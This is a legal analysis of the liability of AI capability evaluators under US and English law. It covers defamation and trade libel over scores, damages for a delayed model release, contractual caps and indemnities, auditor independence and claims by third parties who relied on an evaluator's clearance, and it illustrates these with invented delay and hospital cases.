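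The Digital Media Law Project's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* argues that *ONY* muddles the already unclear distinction between fact and opinion. Tushnet (2023) observes in *Third Circuit follows Second in protecting medical journals against trade libel claims* that courts treat scientific claims as opinion when sophisticated readers get the details, but as fact in ordinary consumer advertising. AI evaluations fall somewhere in between, because experts read the full report while everyone else may see only one sentence in a news story. Most evaluators also publish on their own websites, without a journal's peer review.

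Still, the two decisions suggest a distinction between disclosed methods on which experts could disagree and inaccurate descriptions of data. METR disclosed that it counted cheating as failure when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts could disagree about that choice, so a claim based on it alone would probably fail. In the delay case, the evaluator misdescribed its own data by saying that failed intrusions had succeeded. The developer should therefore overcome the opinion defence, at least as to the score.

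### Proving actual malice

A public figure suing for defamation or trade libel in the US must show that the score was false and must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". In *Compuware*, both sides accepted that a publicly held company was a public figure. The best-known AI developers would probably qualify because they take a prominent part in public debate about AI safety, though a small company that has sought no attention might not.

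"Actual malice" refers to what the speaker believed at the time, not to spite. The Sixth Circuit explained that deliberately avoiding the truth can be enough to show it, but failing to investigate is not, even if a prudent person would have investigated. Compuware alleged that a Moody's analyst had a conflict of interest and that the report left out favourable facts. The court was not persuaded, particularly because Moody's had sent Compuware a draft and made the only factual correction it requested, deleting one word from IBM's name.

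Showing the developer a draft helps the evaluator, because a developer that reads the score and raises no objection will find it hard to prove later that the evaluator knew the score was wrong. But if the developer points to ten failed intrusions that the scoring software marked as successes, and the evaluator publishes without looking at them, a court could infer that the evaluator was avoiding the truth.

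The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984) shows how much error the standard tolerates. The nonprofit Consumers Union had written in its magazine, *Consumer Reports*, that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that they wandered only along the wall between the speakers. The article's author said he had meant this, but the judge did not believe him and found actual malice. The Supreme Court agreed with the court of appeals that the evidence of actual malice was insufficient, and held that appeal judges must examine such evidence for themselves in such cases.

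In *Bose*, the Court did not decide whether every public figure that sues over criticism of a product has to prove actual malice. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that the company had not contested that standard on appeal, so the Court only assumed that it applied. Lower courts have often applied it. It also matters little that an evaluator is not a newspaper. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told the House Financial Services Committee that the amendment generally protects media and non-media speakers equally.

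In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers in a private report that a builder had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court allowed presumed and punitive damages without proof of actual malice because the report did not concern a public matter. A developer might make the same argument against an evaluator that confidentially sends a false score to the developer's investors, although the dangers of a powerful AI model are of far more public interest than one builder's credit.

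The most worrying case for evaluators is the Ninth Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003). In 1988 Consumers Union tested whether the Suzuki Samurai would roll over. Its professional drivers took the car through the usual course 37 times without tipping it. A senior manager then drove the car and tipped it on his tenth run. Staff redesigned the course to reproduce the tipping, and the Samurai tipped several times on the new course, but its competitors did not. A former employee testified that an editor had said during the first tests, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will."

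The Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find that Consumers Union had rigged the test, and that its need for money after taking on debt for a new headquarters supported that inference. The court refused a rehearing by 13 votes to 11, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Supreme Court denies review Suzuki v. Consumers Union*). The parties later resolved the case, so no jury decided whether the test was rigged.

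Good elicitation closely resembles the testing in *Suzuki*. An evaluator tries a task 37 times without success, then changes the prompt or the tools and keeps going until the model succeeds. Staff may well cheer when it does. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the full court to rehear *Suzuki*, argued that any conscientious researcher would redesign a test to look for a suspected flaw, and that Consumers Union had told readers about the change. For AI testing, his argument is the stronger one, because a model that succeeds only on the fortieth attempt still has the capability. But the court did not adopt his view. An evaluator should publish the number of attempts and the changes it made, and if it compares similar models, it should test them the same way.

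None of this evidence exists in the delay case as described. The evaluator made a careless mistake and believed its score. If it had no contract with the developer, the trade libel claim should fail in the US even though the score was provably false.

### Statutes against suits over public speech

Many US states have anti-SLAPP statutes, which let a defendant challenge such a claim early. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit brought to punish or silence someone for speaking on a public issue. In California, the evaluator must first show that the claim arises from protected speech or petitioning. The developer must then show a probability of winning, normally without further access to the evaluator's documents, and generally pays the evaluator's legal fees if it fails. The lack of access is a serious obstacle when the developer has to prove what the evaluator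 believed, since the best evidence is in the evaluator's internal messages. Federal courts disagree about how far these state statutes apply in federal cases.

An evaluator cannot count on this protection for private reports. In *FilmOn.com v. DoubleVerify* (2019), DoubleVerify had sent paying clients confidential reports that labelled a website as a source of copyright infringement and adult material. The California Supreme Court held that the anti-SLAPP statute did not cover the reports, because they did not contribute to public discussion of those issues. A threshold report published online has a much stronger claim to protection than one sent only to a client.

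Equivalent laws in Europe are narrower. The EU's 2024 directive lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims over public participation early, but only in cases with cross-border implications. The UK's 2023 anti-SLAPP provisions concern speech about economic crime. An English evaluator would rely more on the ordinary defences of truth, honest opinion and publication in the public interest. Statements in a peer-reviewed scientific journal also have a special defence, unless they were made with malice.

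### Whether the law should allow these suits

The best argument for allowing these contract claims comes from Judge John Rogers, who dissented on the contract claim in *Compuware*. He reasoned that the state imposes duties in tort, whereas parties to a contract accept their duties voluntarily, and that people often give up some freedom of speech by contract. He imagined a car dealer who pays a radio station to say that his cars "don't waste gas", but the announcer says that they "don't last long". If the dealer had to prove malice and could not, he would not even get his money back. Rogers added that a rating agency worried about implied duties could spell out its obligations in the contract.

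This argument is persuasive for hired evaluators, because a developer that pays $400,000 for a careful test should have some remedy if nobody checked the scoring. It does not cover evaluators that promised the developer nothing. For those cases, Washington Legal Foundation's *Court Asked to Let Businesses Protect Their Good Name from False Reports* (2000) argued in support of Suzuki that denying relief imposes high costs on businesses and consumers. A wrong finding that a model crossed a threshold could keep the model from people who would benefit from it.

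Kozinski countered that the proper answer to a poor experiment is a better one. Juries can easily second-guess a test's design, and defending a suit is expensive even for a defendant that wins. By September 1999, Consumers Union had reportedly spent more than $10 million on the Suzuki case and a similar suit by Isuzu; $10 million is half the assets of the evaluator in the invented cases. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Judge Warren Ferguson, who dissented from the *Suzuki* decision itself, warned that any deficiency in a consumer group's test could become grounds for litigation.

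This argument is stronger than the case for liability when the evaluator was uninvited. An AI developer needs a lawsuit less than most businesses that receive a bad review do, because it has the model and the computing power to repeat almost any test. It can publish its own results or hire a second evaluator, whom the public will trust more than the developer.

### The $300 million claim

A developer that proves breach of contract still has to prove its loss. US courts award lost profits only if the claimant proves them with reasonable certainty. In *Kenford Co. v. County of Erie* (1986), New York's highest court refused to award 20 years of expected profits from managing a stadium that the county had promised to build but never did, because the projections rested on too many assumptions. A developer with years of sales data has better evidence than the claimant in *Kenford* did, but a new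 model has no sales record, and the market may change within weeks. English courts are more willing to estimate lost profits, and can award a percentage of the profit to reflect the chance that the developer would have earned it.

The lost-profit calculation also has to subtract the costs the developer saved, including the cost of computing power it could use for something else. Customers who kept paying for the developer's older model reduce the loss further. If they brought in half the profit the new model would have earned, the $300 million loss falls to $150 million.

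The largest dispute would concern whether the developer lost sales or merely made them later. A claim of $300 million for a 90-day delay amounts to about $3.3 million a day. If a competitor would make the model obsolete on a fixed date regardless of when it went on sale, the delay permanently removes 90 days of profit, and the full $300 million may be a fair estimate. If the model would instead sell for 720 days whenever it was released, for a total profit of $2.4 billion, the delay only postpones that profit by 90 days. At 10% a year, the cost of waiting is about 2.5% of the total, or $59 million. The developer's internal forecasts would probably be the best evidence of which case is closer to the truth.

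Contract law also excludes losses that the parties could not reasonably have foreseen. Delay is the obvious result of reporting a crossing, so this rule may not help the evaluator much. The evaluator could argue instead that nobody accepts liability for 750 times their fee. The House of Lords took a related view in *The Achilleas* (2008), where a charterer returned a ship nine days late and the owner lost part of the value of its next contract. The owner recovered about $158,000 instead of the $1.36 million it claimed, and some of the judges reasoned that the charterer had not assumed responsibility for the larger loss. In the US, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, says that courts may limit damages to avoid disproportionate compensation. Courts rarely use that power, so evaluators would do better to agree on a cap in the contract.

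The developer cannot recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided, but the evaluator has to prove that they were avoidable. If a second firm could have repeated the tests in ten days for $400,000, the developer's recoverable loss should stop at about $34 million, including the fee. That would still bankrupt an evaluator with $20 million. With $3.3 million at stake each day, a court could expect the developer to have somebody read a few transcripts, even if the developer argues that it had no reason to suspect an error. The few hours of work that would have exposed the evaluator's negligence would also have shown the developer the mistake.

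Finally, unless the finding was a binding determination, the evaluator would argue that the developer's own decision caused the delay. This argument is fairly weak where the developer followed its published safety framework, since both sides expected the report to delay the release. It is stronger if the developer went beyond what the framework required. If adding and testing safeguards would have taken 30 days and the developer waited another 60 to release the model alongside a new product, the finding accounts for only about $100 million of the claim.

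The same argument is much stronger for an evaluator that published uninvited. A developer whose own tests show no crossing and who says so publicly has no obvious reason to delay release for 90 days. It would have a better claim for business lost from customers who cancelled after reading the report, as the bond buyers did in *Jefferson County*, but it would have to identify those customers and prove malice.

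## Contract terms that limit or shift the evaluator's liability

A contract can remove nearly everything an evaluator would otherwise owe the developer, but it cannot remove the rights of people who didn't sign it. At most, it can require the developer to pay for their claims against the evaluator. The invented terms below could apply to the $400,000 evaluation in both cases.

| Clause | Sample term | Whom it binds |
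|---|---|---|
| Cap | The evaluator owes the developer at most $400,000 in total | The developer |
| Exclusion of lost profit | The evaluator does not compensate the developer for lost profit | The developer |
| Indemnity | The developer pays outsiders' claims against the evaluator and the cost of defending them, even if the evaluator was negligent | The developer, though outsiders can still sue the evaluator |
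| Non-reliance statement | Only the developer may rely on the report | Nobody outside the contract, though it warns them |
| Publication right | The evaluator may publish its conclusions once the developer has had 14 days to remove trade secrets | Both parties |

### The delay case

Under these terms, a developer that proves its full $300 million loss recovers at most $400,000, or about 0.13% of it. The same limit applies if the claim is reduced to $34 million, as it might be if the developer should have hired a second firm to repeat the tests. The exclusion bars recovery of lost profit, so the developer can claim only expenses such as the second firm's fee.

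An exclusion clause should name lost profit, because English courts have usually held that excluding "consequential loss" does not cover profit lost as the natural result of a breach, and US courts also treat some lost profit as a direct loss. A cap on liability for breach of contract may also fail to cover a negligence claim. The contract in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (Liu, 2025), a California Supreme Court case about barbecue sauce, named lost profit and covered claims "regardless of the form". It based the cap on gross revenue over the previous 24 months. Under a similar formula, an evaluator that had earned $400,000 from each of ten evaluations in that period would have a cap of $4 million.

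### The hospital case

Liability caps normally cover only claims between the contracting parties. The barbecue sauce contract, for example, limited each company's liability "to the other party". If the injured patients win a $50 million judgment against the evaluator, the cap does not reduce it. The non-reliance statement does not help either, because the patients' claim does not depend on having read the report. Without an indemnity, the evaluator loses all of its $20 million and the patients are still owed $30 million.

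Under the sample indemnity, the developer has to pay the $50 million and the legal costs. But other claims from the attack that injured the patients may bankrupt the developer. If its unsecured creditors receive 10 cents on the dollar, the indemnity yields $5 million, and the patients can still pursue the evaluator for the rest.

Poor drafting can make the indemnity nearly worthless even if the developer is solvent:

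- A mutual cap, like the one in the barbecue sauce contract, may limit what the developer owes under the indemnity. At $400,000, that would cover less than 1% of the judgment.
- California's civil code distinguishes an indemnity against liability from one against claims or damages. Under the second kind, the evaluator normally has to pay first and seek reimbursement afterwards, and an evaluator with $20 million cannot pay $50 million.
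- Courts often refuse to read an indemnity as covering the protected party's own negligence unless the wording is clear.

A developer's purchasing terms may require the evaluator to indemnify the developer, since companies often require suppliers to cover claims arising from their work. In the hospital case, the evaluator could then have to reimburse the developer for the patients' claims. An evaluator that focuses on its own liability cap could miss such a clause.

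The non-reliance statement matters more against an investor or customer who read the report. The evaluator can cite it as evidence that it accepted no responsibility towards them and that their reliance was unreasonable. English law limits this protection. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords held that a surveyor could not use a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house who had relied on his careless valuation. A court would probably be less sympathetic to a large company buying AI services, because the company could commission its own tests.

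### When courts disregard a limit

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for fraud, willful injury or a violation of law. In *New England Country Foods*, a company alleged that its manufacturer had secretly offered to copy its sauce and sell the copy directly to the grocery chain Trader Joe's. A federal trial court dismissed the suit, reasoning that the contract limited damages without eliminating liability. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that section 1668 invalidates any limit on damages for willful injury, even between businesses that negotiated the clause. Justice Liu reasoned that the legislature did not intend to let people agree on how much they would owe for willfully injuring each other.

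The court held, however, that section 1668 does not invalidate a cap on liability for breach of contract, even a deliberate breach, unless the defendant also violated a separate legal duty. Suppose the evaluator promises to run 40 tasks but runs only 20 to save money. If it reports that it ran 20, it has broken its contract but can still invoke the cap. If it reports that it ran all 40, the developer can allege fraud, and a cap cannot limit liability for fraud.

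The most useful precedent for evaluators is *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems USA* (2012), a case about a contract to study food disinfection equipment. As Liu recounts, the California appeal court enforced a clause excluding lost profits against claims for breach of contract and negligence. It would not have enforced the clause against fraud, but the fraud claim failed because the claimant had not shown wrongdoing independent of the contract. Under this precedent, the cap should hold in the delay case if the scoring error was an ordinary mistake.

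California generally refuses to enforce releases from liability for gross negligence, which its courts define as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. An evaluator that ran the tests properly but did not read a sample of the results probably showed more care than that. The developer would have a better argument for gross negligence if the evaluator's staff had seen the software misclassify failed intrusions in earlier tests and nobody had investigated. Both sides would spend heavily on this question because $299.6 million would depend on it.

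Section 1668 may be a greater danger to auditors whose work comes under AB 1405, California's AI auditor law, because the section covers even negligent violations of law. In *Health Net of California v. Department of Health Services* (2003), a state appeal court refused to enforce a clause that barred damages for violating a welfare statute. If an auditor negligently fails to report a gap in its evidence that AB 1405 requires it to disclose, and the developer can sue for that violation, the liability cap may not apply.

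Other US states have similar rules on willful wrongdoing, though their treatment of gross negligence varies. New York's rule also covers clauses that limit damages for gross negligence to a nominal sum. The evaluator would argue that its entire $400,000 fee is not nominal, while the developer would argue that it is nominal compared with a $300 million loss.

In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. For other losses from negligence, the evaluator must show that the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. Where the limit is a fixed sum, the court must consider what resources the evaluator had and whether it could have obtained insurance. The act does not treat gross negligence as a separate category.

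A claimant would cite *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), which the House of Lords decided under an earlier reasonableness test. A merchant supplied the wrong cabbage seed for about £200, the farmers lost about £61,000, and the contract limited damages to the price. The Lords refused to enforce the limit, partly because the merchant could have insured against the loss without raising its prices much. The evaluator has a better case than the seed merchant did. The developer is far richer, negotiated with legal advice and can repeat the tests, and the evaluator may not be able to afford insurance for a $300 million loss. But if the evaluator could have afforded $5 million of cover, a $400,000 cap would be harder to justify.

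The act does not control every cap. If the evaluator breaks a strict promise to use a particular scoring method, rather than a promise to take care, the reasonableness test applies only if the developer contracted on the evaluator's standard terms. The act's main controls also do not apply if another country's law would have governed the contract had the parties not chosen English law. Two US companies could therefore avoid these controls by choosing English law, though they still could not exclude liability for their own fraud.

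### Whether an indemnity compromises independence

An indemnity protects the evaluator at the expense of the company it is supposed to judge. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long objected to this arrangement in financial auditing. According to staff guidance in the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), an auditor is not independent if its client indemnifies it for its own negligence. The staff also object to a clause that releases the auditor from costs caused by management's knowing misrepresentations. These are staff views rather than binding rules. The SEC's own reason, as quoted by the law firm Norris McLaughlin, is that indemnity removes or weakens "one of the major stimuli to objective and unbiased consideration" of an audit's problems.

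The SEC accused the accounting firm Prager Metis of violating auditor independence rules because clients had agreed to cover the firm's liabilities arising from false or incomplete information they gave it. The firm argued that most of these clauses did not cover its own negligence. According to Auditor Liability Bulletin's *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss SEC Claims for Independence Violations* (2024), a federal court in Florida let the case proceed because even such a limited indemnity could weaken an auditor's incentive to investigate what its client told it. The court also noted that two of the firm's partners had voiced concerns and that the body overseeing public company auditors had warned the firm. The firm later settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC announced combined civil penalties of $1 million. The ruling did not establish that every indemnity destroys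 independence. An analysis on JD Supra argues that SEC staff greatly expanded the original rule in 2004 by applying it to indemnities that do not cover the auditor's own negligence.

The SEC's rules do not govern AI capability tests, and part of their justification is specific to financial auditors. *Who Watches the Watchers*, a dissent by SEC commissioners Lee and Crenshaw, cites the Supreme Court's description of the auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and investors. An evaluator that sends a private score to a developer's engineers has no comparable role, but one that publishes a clearance for the public to rely on comes much closer, as does an auditor that Illinois law requires a developer to hire.

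The argument about incentives applies more widely, but it is weaker for an evaluator with few assets. An evaluator with $20 million loses everything whether the judgment is $50 million or $5 billion, so liability above $20 million gives it little more reason to be careful. An indemnity that covers only the excess therefore removes little deterrence, while one that covers losses from the first dollar removes most of it. The parties could agree that the evaluator pays the first $2 million, five times its fee, and the developer pays the rest. In the hospital case, the evaluator would pay $2 million and the developer $48 million.

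An evaluator that depends on the developer's promise to pay $48 million has a financial interest in the developer staying solvent, so it may hesitate to publish findings that threaten the company. The SEC staff raise a similar concern about unpaid audit fees, which can appear to give an auditor a direct interest in its client's results. Insurance avoids this conflict because the insurer is not the company under test.

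An indemnity for harm caused by the developer's own false information is easier to defend. For example, a developer might supply a weaker model for evaluation than the one it releases. An evaluator without access to internal systems cannot detect the switch, so the indemnity removes no useful incentive. But if the evaluator has that access and its task includes checking the model's identity, the Florida court's reasoning applies fully.

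Caps raise the same concern to a lesser degree, since they reduce what a careless evaluator pays but leave outsiders' claims intact. For company audits, the UK's Companies Act 2006 generally voids indemnities for an auditor's negligence but permits a limit on liability if shareholders approve it and it is fair and reasonable. That distinction seems sensible for AI evaluators too. With a $400,000 cap, however, the evaluator risks only 2% of its assets on a claim by the developer, which gives it little incentive to check its software.

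### What the public can see of real agreements

Liability terms between leading developers and private evaluators are generally not public. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts as individually negotiated and strictly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how common caps and indemnities are. They recommend standard terms, partly to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors.

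OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. The excerpts cover publication and confidentiality but contain no liability cap, indemnity or other liability clause, and they define the agreement's own terms as confidential. Some official documents are easier to find, such as NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a model agreement for companies that submit AI applications to one of the institute's evaluation programmes.

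Publication terms affect liability even though they do not mention damages. One of OpenAI's excerpts requires the company's written approval before an evaluator publishes. A developer could use that power to remove a caveat that the evaluator needs for its defence, so the evaluator should have the right to withhold its name or tell readers that something important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This reassures readers, but it is also a factual claim that METR has to get right.

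Commercial contracts often exclude breaches of confidentiality from the liability cap. An evaluator with such a contract could owe more for publishing a correct finding without permission than for reporting a wrong one. Confidentiality can also make it harder for the evaluator to defend itself if a patient sues. Another of OpenAI's excerpts permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, if the evaluator tries to limit them. An evaluator would benefit from seeking a broader right to show its transcripts to its lawyers, its insurer and the court.

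### Unpaid evaluations

A liability cap equal to the fee is zero if the evaluator works for free, as METR does for its risk assessments. Courts may treat a zero cap as a complete exclusion of liability, which is harder to justify than a modest limit. However, the lack of a fee also makes it more reasonable for the evaluator to refuse a large risk. OpenAI offers evaluators money, credits for using its models, or both, and some evaluators decline payment. If an evaluator accepts only credits, the parties may disagree about whether the credits count as a fee. Setting the cap at a fixed sum avoids both problems.

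An unpaid evaluator can still have a contract with the developer, because giving access in return for a promise of confidentiality can be enough to create one. Without a contract, the evaluator has no contractual cap or indemnity, but a clear disclaimer can still help. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an English bank that had carelessly given a free credit reference escaped liability because it gave the reference "without responsibility".

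An indemnity is more attractive to an unpaid evaluator, which has no fee to offset the risk of a $50 million judgment. But the indemnity would also tie the evaluator financially to the developer, and METR refuses payment to avoid such ties.

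## Claims for financial loss by people who relied on a clearance

A person who loses money because an evaluator wrongly cleared a model will usually have no contract with the evaluator. The closest precedents are claims against auditors who carelessly approved a company's false accounts. An auditor owes a duty of care to the company that hired it, but courts disagree about which lenders, investors and other readers can also sue.

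Suppose that the developer in the hospital case withdraws the model after the attack. Four claimants then sue the evaluator for purely financial losses:

- A bank paid $5 million for access to the model, which it can no longer use. The developer had given it the report beforehand.
- An insurer paid $10 million under a policy covering the developer's liability. The evaluator knew that the developer would send the insurer the report and that the insurer would use it to decide whether to offer that policy.
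- An investor lost $2 million on shares in the developer, which he bought after reading a summary on the evaluator's website.
- A laundry that serves the hospital lost a week's trade. It never saw the report.

### New York's rule

New York's strict approach goes back to *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, a 1931 decision of the state's Court of Appeals. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified a balance sheet that put the net worth of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, at about $1.07 million. Stern was insolvent, and its staff had falsified the books. Touche supplied 32 numbered copies of the balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders and others, but nobody told Touche about Ultramares, a finance company that lent Stern money after seeing one. After Stern went bankrupt, Ultramares sued Touche, and a jury awarded it about $188,000 for negligence.

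Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit negligent, but he rejected the negligence claim. He reasoned that if auditors owed a duty of care to everyone who read a certificate, one slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the case with *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), in which public weighers had certified the weight of a load of beans and given the buyer a copy. The buyer could sue because the whole purpose of the certificate was to tell him how much he was buying.

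New York courts now apply a three-part test from *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985). The auditor must have known that the report would serve a particular purpose and that a known party intended to rely on it for that purpose. The auditor must also have done something that linked it to that party and showed it understood that the party would rely on the report. Frequent direct contact with a lender met this test, but in a later case an unsolicited phone call from a lender did not. In New York, the insurer would therefore need evidence of direct dealings with the evaluator, such as a meeting in which the evaluator answered its questions about the report. Evidence that the evaluator knew of the insurer's plans would not be enough.

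This rule does not protect an evaluator that claims knowledge it lacks. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books, and a jury could find that nobody had checked. Cardozo therefore ordered a new trial on a separate claim for fraud, which an auditor's expected readers can bring even if the auditor does not know their names. He added that gross negligence can be evidence of fraud. An evaluator runs a similar risk if it writes "we tested the release version" when it is relying only on what the developer said. It would be safer to write "the developer told us that this was the release version".

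### Section 552 of the Restatement

Most US states take a middle course based on section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which covers people who carelessly supply false information in the course of business. They are liable for financial loss to those who justifiably rely on it in their own business transactions, within two limits:

- The claimant must belong to a limited group that the supplier intended to guide, or knew that its client intended to guide.
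- The claimant must have relied on the information in the transaction that the supplier knew it was meant to influence, or in a substantially similar one.

The supplier can be liable without knowing the claimant's name. An auditor who knows that a company will use the audit to borrow $50,000 can be liable to whichever bank makes the loan. But if the auditor agreed that only one named bank would receive the report, other lenders cannot sue. A business also cannot sue if it planned to sell the company goods on credit but instead bought a controlling interest in it, because that purchase is a much larger risk than the auditor accepted.

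The California Supreme Court defended this approach at length in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). The accounting firm Arthur Young had approved accounts in which Osborne Computer, a maker of portable computers, reported a 1982 profit of $69,000. Osborne went bankrupt in 1983, and investors sued Arthur Young. Their expert found more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and put the true result at a loss of over $3 million. A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence. The Supreme Court reversed the award, holding that only the client can sue an auditor for general negligence, while readers who come within the limits of section 552 can sue for negligent misrepresentation.

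The insurer falls within those limits because the evaluator knew who would use the report and for what decision. The bank's position depends on what the developer told the evaluator. If the developer said it would show the report to banks considering a purchase, the bank belongs to a limited group. If the report was only meant to help the developer decide on release, the bank does not, even though the evaluator could have guessed that sales staff would find the report useful.

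Section 5 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm* (2020) keeps both limits. According to its commentary, defendants are liable because they invited the claimant to rely.

Section 552 also has a broader rule, under which anyone with a public duty to give information can be liable to the whole class of people the duty is meant to protect. The bank might use this rule against an auditor working under the Illinois law that requires annual audits from 2028, but it would have to show that the legislature meant to protect purchases of access as well as public safety, which seems doubtful. A regulator has a better argument that the auditor intended it to rely on the audit. In the California Court of Appeal's *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court* (1998), the state's insurance commissioner said he would have acted sooner against a failing insurer if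 its audit had been accurate. The court let his claim proceed because insurers had to file such reports with him and the auditor knew it.

### Foreseeable readers

In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), the New Jersey Supreme Court went much further, holding that an auditor owes a duty to anyone it should reasonably foresee receiving the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. The Rosenblums had sold their businesses to Giant Stores, a discount retailer, in return for Giant shares that became worthless. Giant's auditor, Touche Ross, had approved accounts that listed assets Giant did not own and left out large debts. The court saw no good reason to treat auditors better than manufacturers, who can be liable to users they have no contract with.

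The bank easily meets this test, because the developer gave it the report to make a sale. The investor probably does not, because he found the summary on the evaluator's website. The California Supreme Court criticised this distinction in *Bily*, because an auditor can foresee just as easily that investors will get a report from a broker or a friend.

Few courts have followed *Rosenblum*. Massachusetts's highest court called the foreseeability test "generally disfavored" and counted only two jurisdictions whose courts had adopted it, in an opinion reproduced in Harvard University's *B. Economic Harm*. But the court applied ordinary negligence principles to bodily injury, so the hospital's patients are in a different position from the bank.

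New Jersey itself restricted *Rosenblum* in 1995 through a statute on accountants, described in NJCPA's *The Privity Law*. The New Jersey Supreme Court applied the statute in *Cast Art Industries, LLC v. KPMG LLP* (2012). KPMG was already auditing Papel when Papel began merger talks with Cast Art. Cast Art lost because it could not show that KPMG knew at the start of the engagement, or agreed later, that Cast Art could rely on the audit. According to Gibbons Law Alert, the court read the statute as an attempt to "restore the concept of privity", meaning a direct relationship like that between parties to a contract.

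Most AI evaluators are not accountants, so *Rosenblum* may still apply to them despite the statute. A New Jersey court might still hesitate to impose a duty on evaluators that the legislature has removed for accountants.

### English law

English courts reached a position close to section 552 through different reasoning. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the House of Lords accepted that someone who gives information carelessly can be liable for financial loss without a contract, but only if they assumed responsibility towards the person who relied on it. An advertising agency had lost about £17,000 by relying on a bank's careless reference, but a disclaimer protected the bank.

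*Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990) limits that duty. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical goods company, and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that Fidelity had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because Parliament required the audit to help shareholders as a body supervise the company, not to help anyone choose investments.

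Under *Caparo*, the claimant must show that the harm was foreseeable, that its relationship with the defendant was close enough, and that a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. For statements, Lord Bridge thought the relationship close enough if the defendant knew that the statement would reach the claimant, or an identifiable class including the claimant, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the claimant would very likely rely on it. The insurer would probably satisfy this test, and the investor would not.

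The table shows whether the evaluator would owe each claimant a duty of care, assuming no disclaimer prevents it. The claimants would still have to prove carelessness, reliance and loss.

| Claimant | New York | Section 552 | *Rosenblum* | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Only with direct dealings | Only if the evaluator knew that such buyers would use the report | Yes | Only if the evaluator knew that such buyers would use the report |
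| Insurer | Only with direct dealings | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Investor | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Laundry | No | No | No | No |

An evaluator can owe a duty to one insurer that receives a private report but none to the thousands of people who read a summary online. This protects METR when it publishes its conclusions for anyone to read. It would lose some of that protection if it knew that a developer planned to give the report to a particular group of investors to raise money.

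### Whether unlimited liability is a realistic fear

If 1,000 customers like the bank each lost $500,000, their claims would total $500 million, or 25 times the evaluator's assets. The evaluator could not have known that total when it agreed to a $400,000 fee, but it could have found out that the insurer was considering a $10 million policy, and then charged more or declined the work. The California Supreme Court put great weight on this kind of advance notice in *Bily*. It also pointed out that an auditor is often much less at fault than the client who prepared the false accounts, and that the client is often bankrupt by the time investors sue.

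In *Rosenblum*, the New Jersey Supreme Court reasoned that auditors can manage the risk. They were apparently able to insure against similar claims under securities law, and could pass the cost on to clients. They could sometimes state in their certificate who was entitled to rely on it. Justice Joyce Kennard, dissenting in *Bily*, added that the liability is not really unlimited, because only people who relied on the accounts can claim, and accounts go out of date within a few years. She suggested that the legislature could cap liability at a percentage of the client's net worth if the burden proved excessive.

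Neither side in *Bily* had much evidence about the effects of wider liability. The majority doubted that it would improve audits and predicted that auditors would avoid young industries in which many companies fail. Justice Kennard, dissenting, replied that nobody had shown that auditors did this in states that already had the wider rule.

AI evaluation strengthens some of these arguments and weakens others. A finding about a model can become outdated within days, which supports Kennard's point about time. But one model can have millions of users, and a developer's net worth is a poor guide to how much those users could lose. The majority also assumed that a lender who wants more protection can commission its own audit. The bank could test the public version but could not examine the unrestricted version or the model's raw reasoning text without the developer's consent. It could more easily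 ask the evaluator for a letter allowing it to rely on the report, or the developer for a warranty.

Section 552 seems the best of these rules for AI evaluators because it holds them liable for risks they knowingly accepted. Its main drawback is the one Kennard identified in audits. A client that wanted a clean report has little reason to complain about receiving one, so if other readers cannot sue either, a careless evaluator may face no claim for financial loss.

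### Actual and justifiable reliance

A claimant to whom the evaluator owed a duty must also prove actual reliance, meaning that it knew of the finding and would have acted differently without it. The investors in *Bily* were company insiders and venture capitalists pursuing one of the fastest-growing companies in the US, and the court doubted that they would have withheld all their money if they had known of the $3 million loss. In the English case *JEB Fasteners v Marks, Bloom & Co* (1981), the claimant had taken over a business mainly to obtain the services of its two directors. Its claim failed because it would have gone ahead even if the accounts had been accurate.

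The bank's records could settle whether it relied on the report. A purchasing policy that forbids buying any model without an independent cyber evaluation would be strong evidence of reliance. If the board approved the purchase a week before the report arrived, the claim would probably fail. The laundry cannot show reliance under any of the rules, because it knew nothing about the report.

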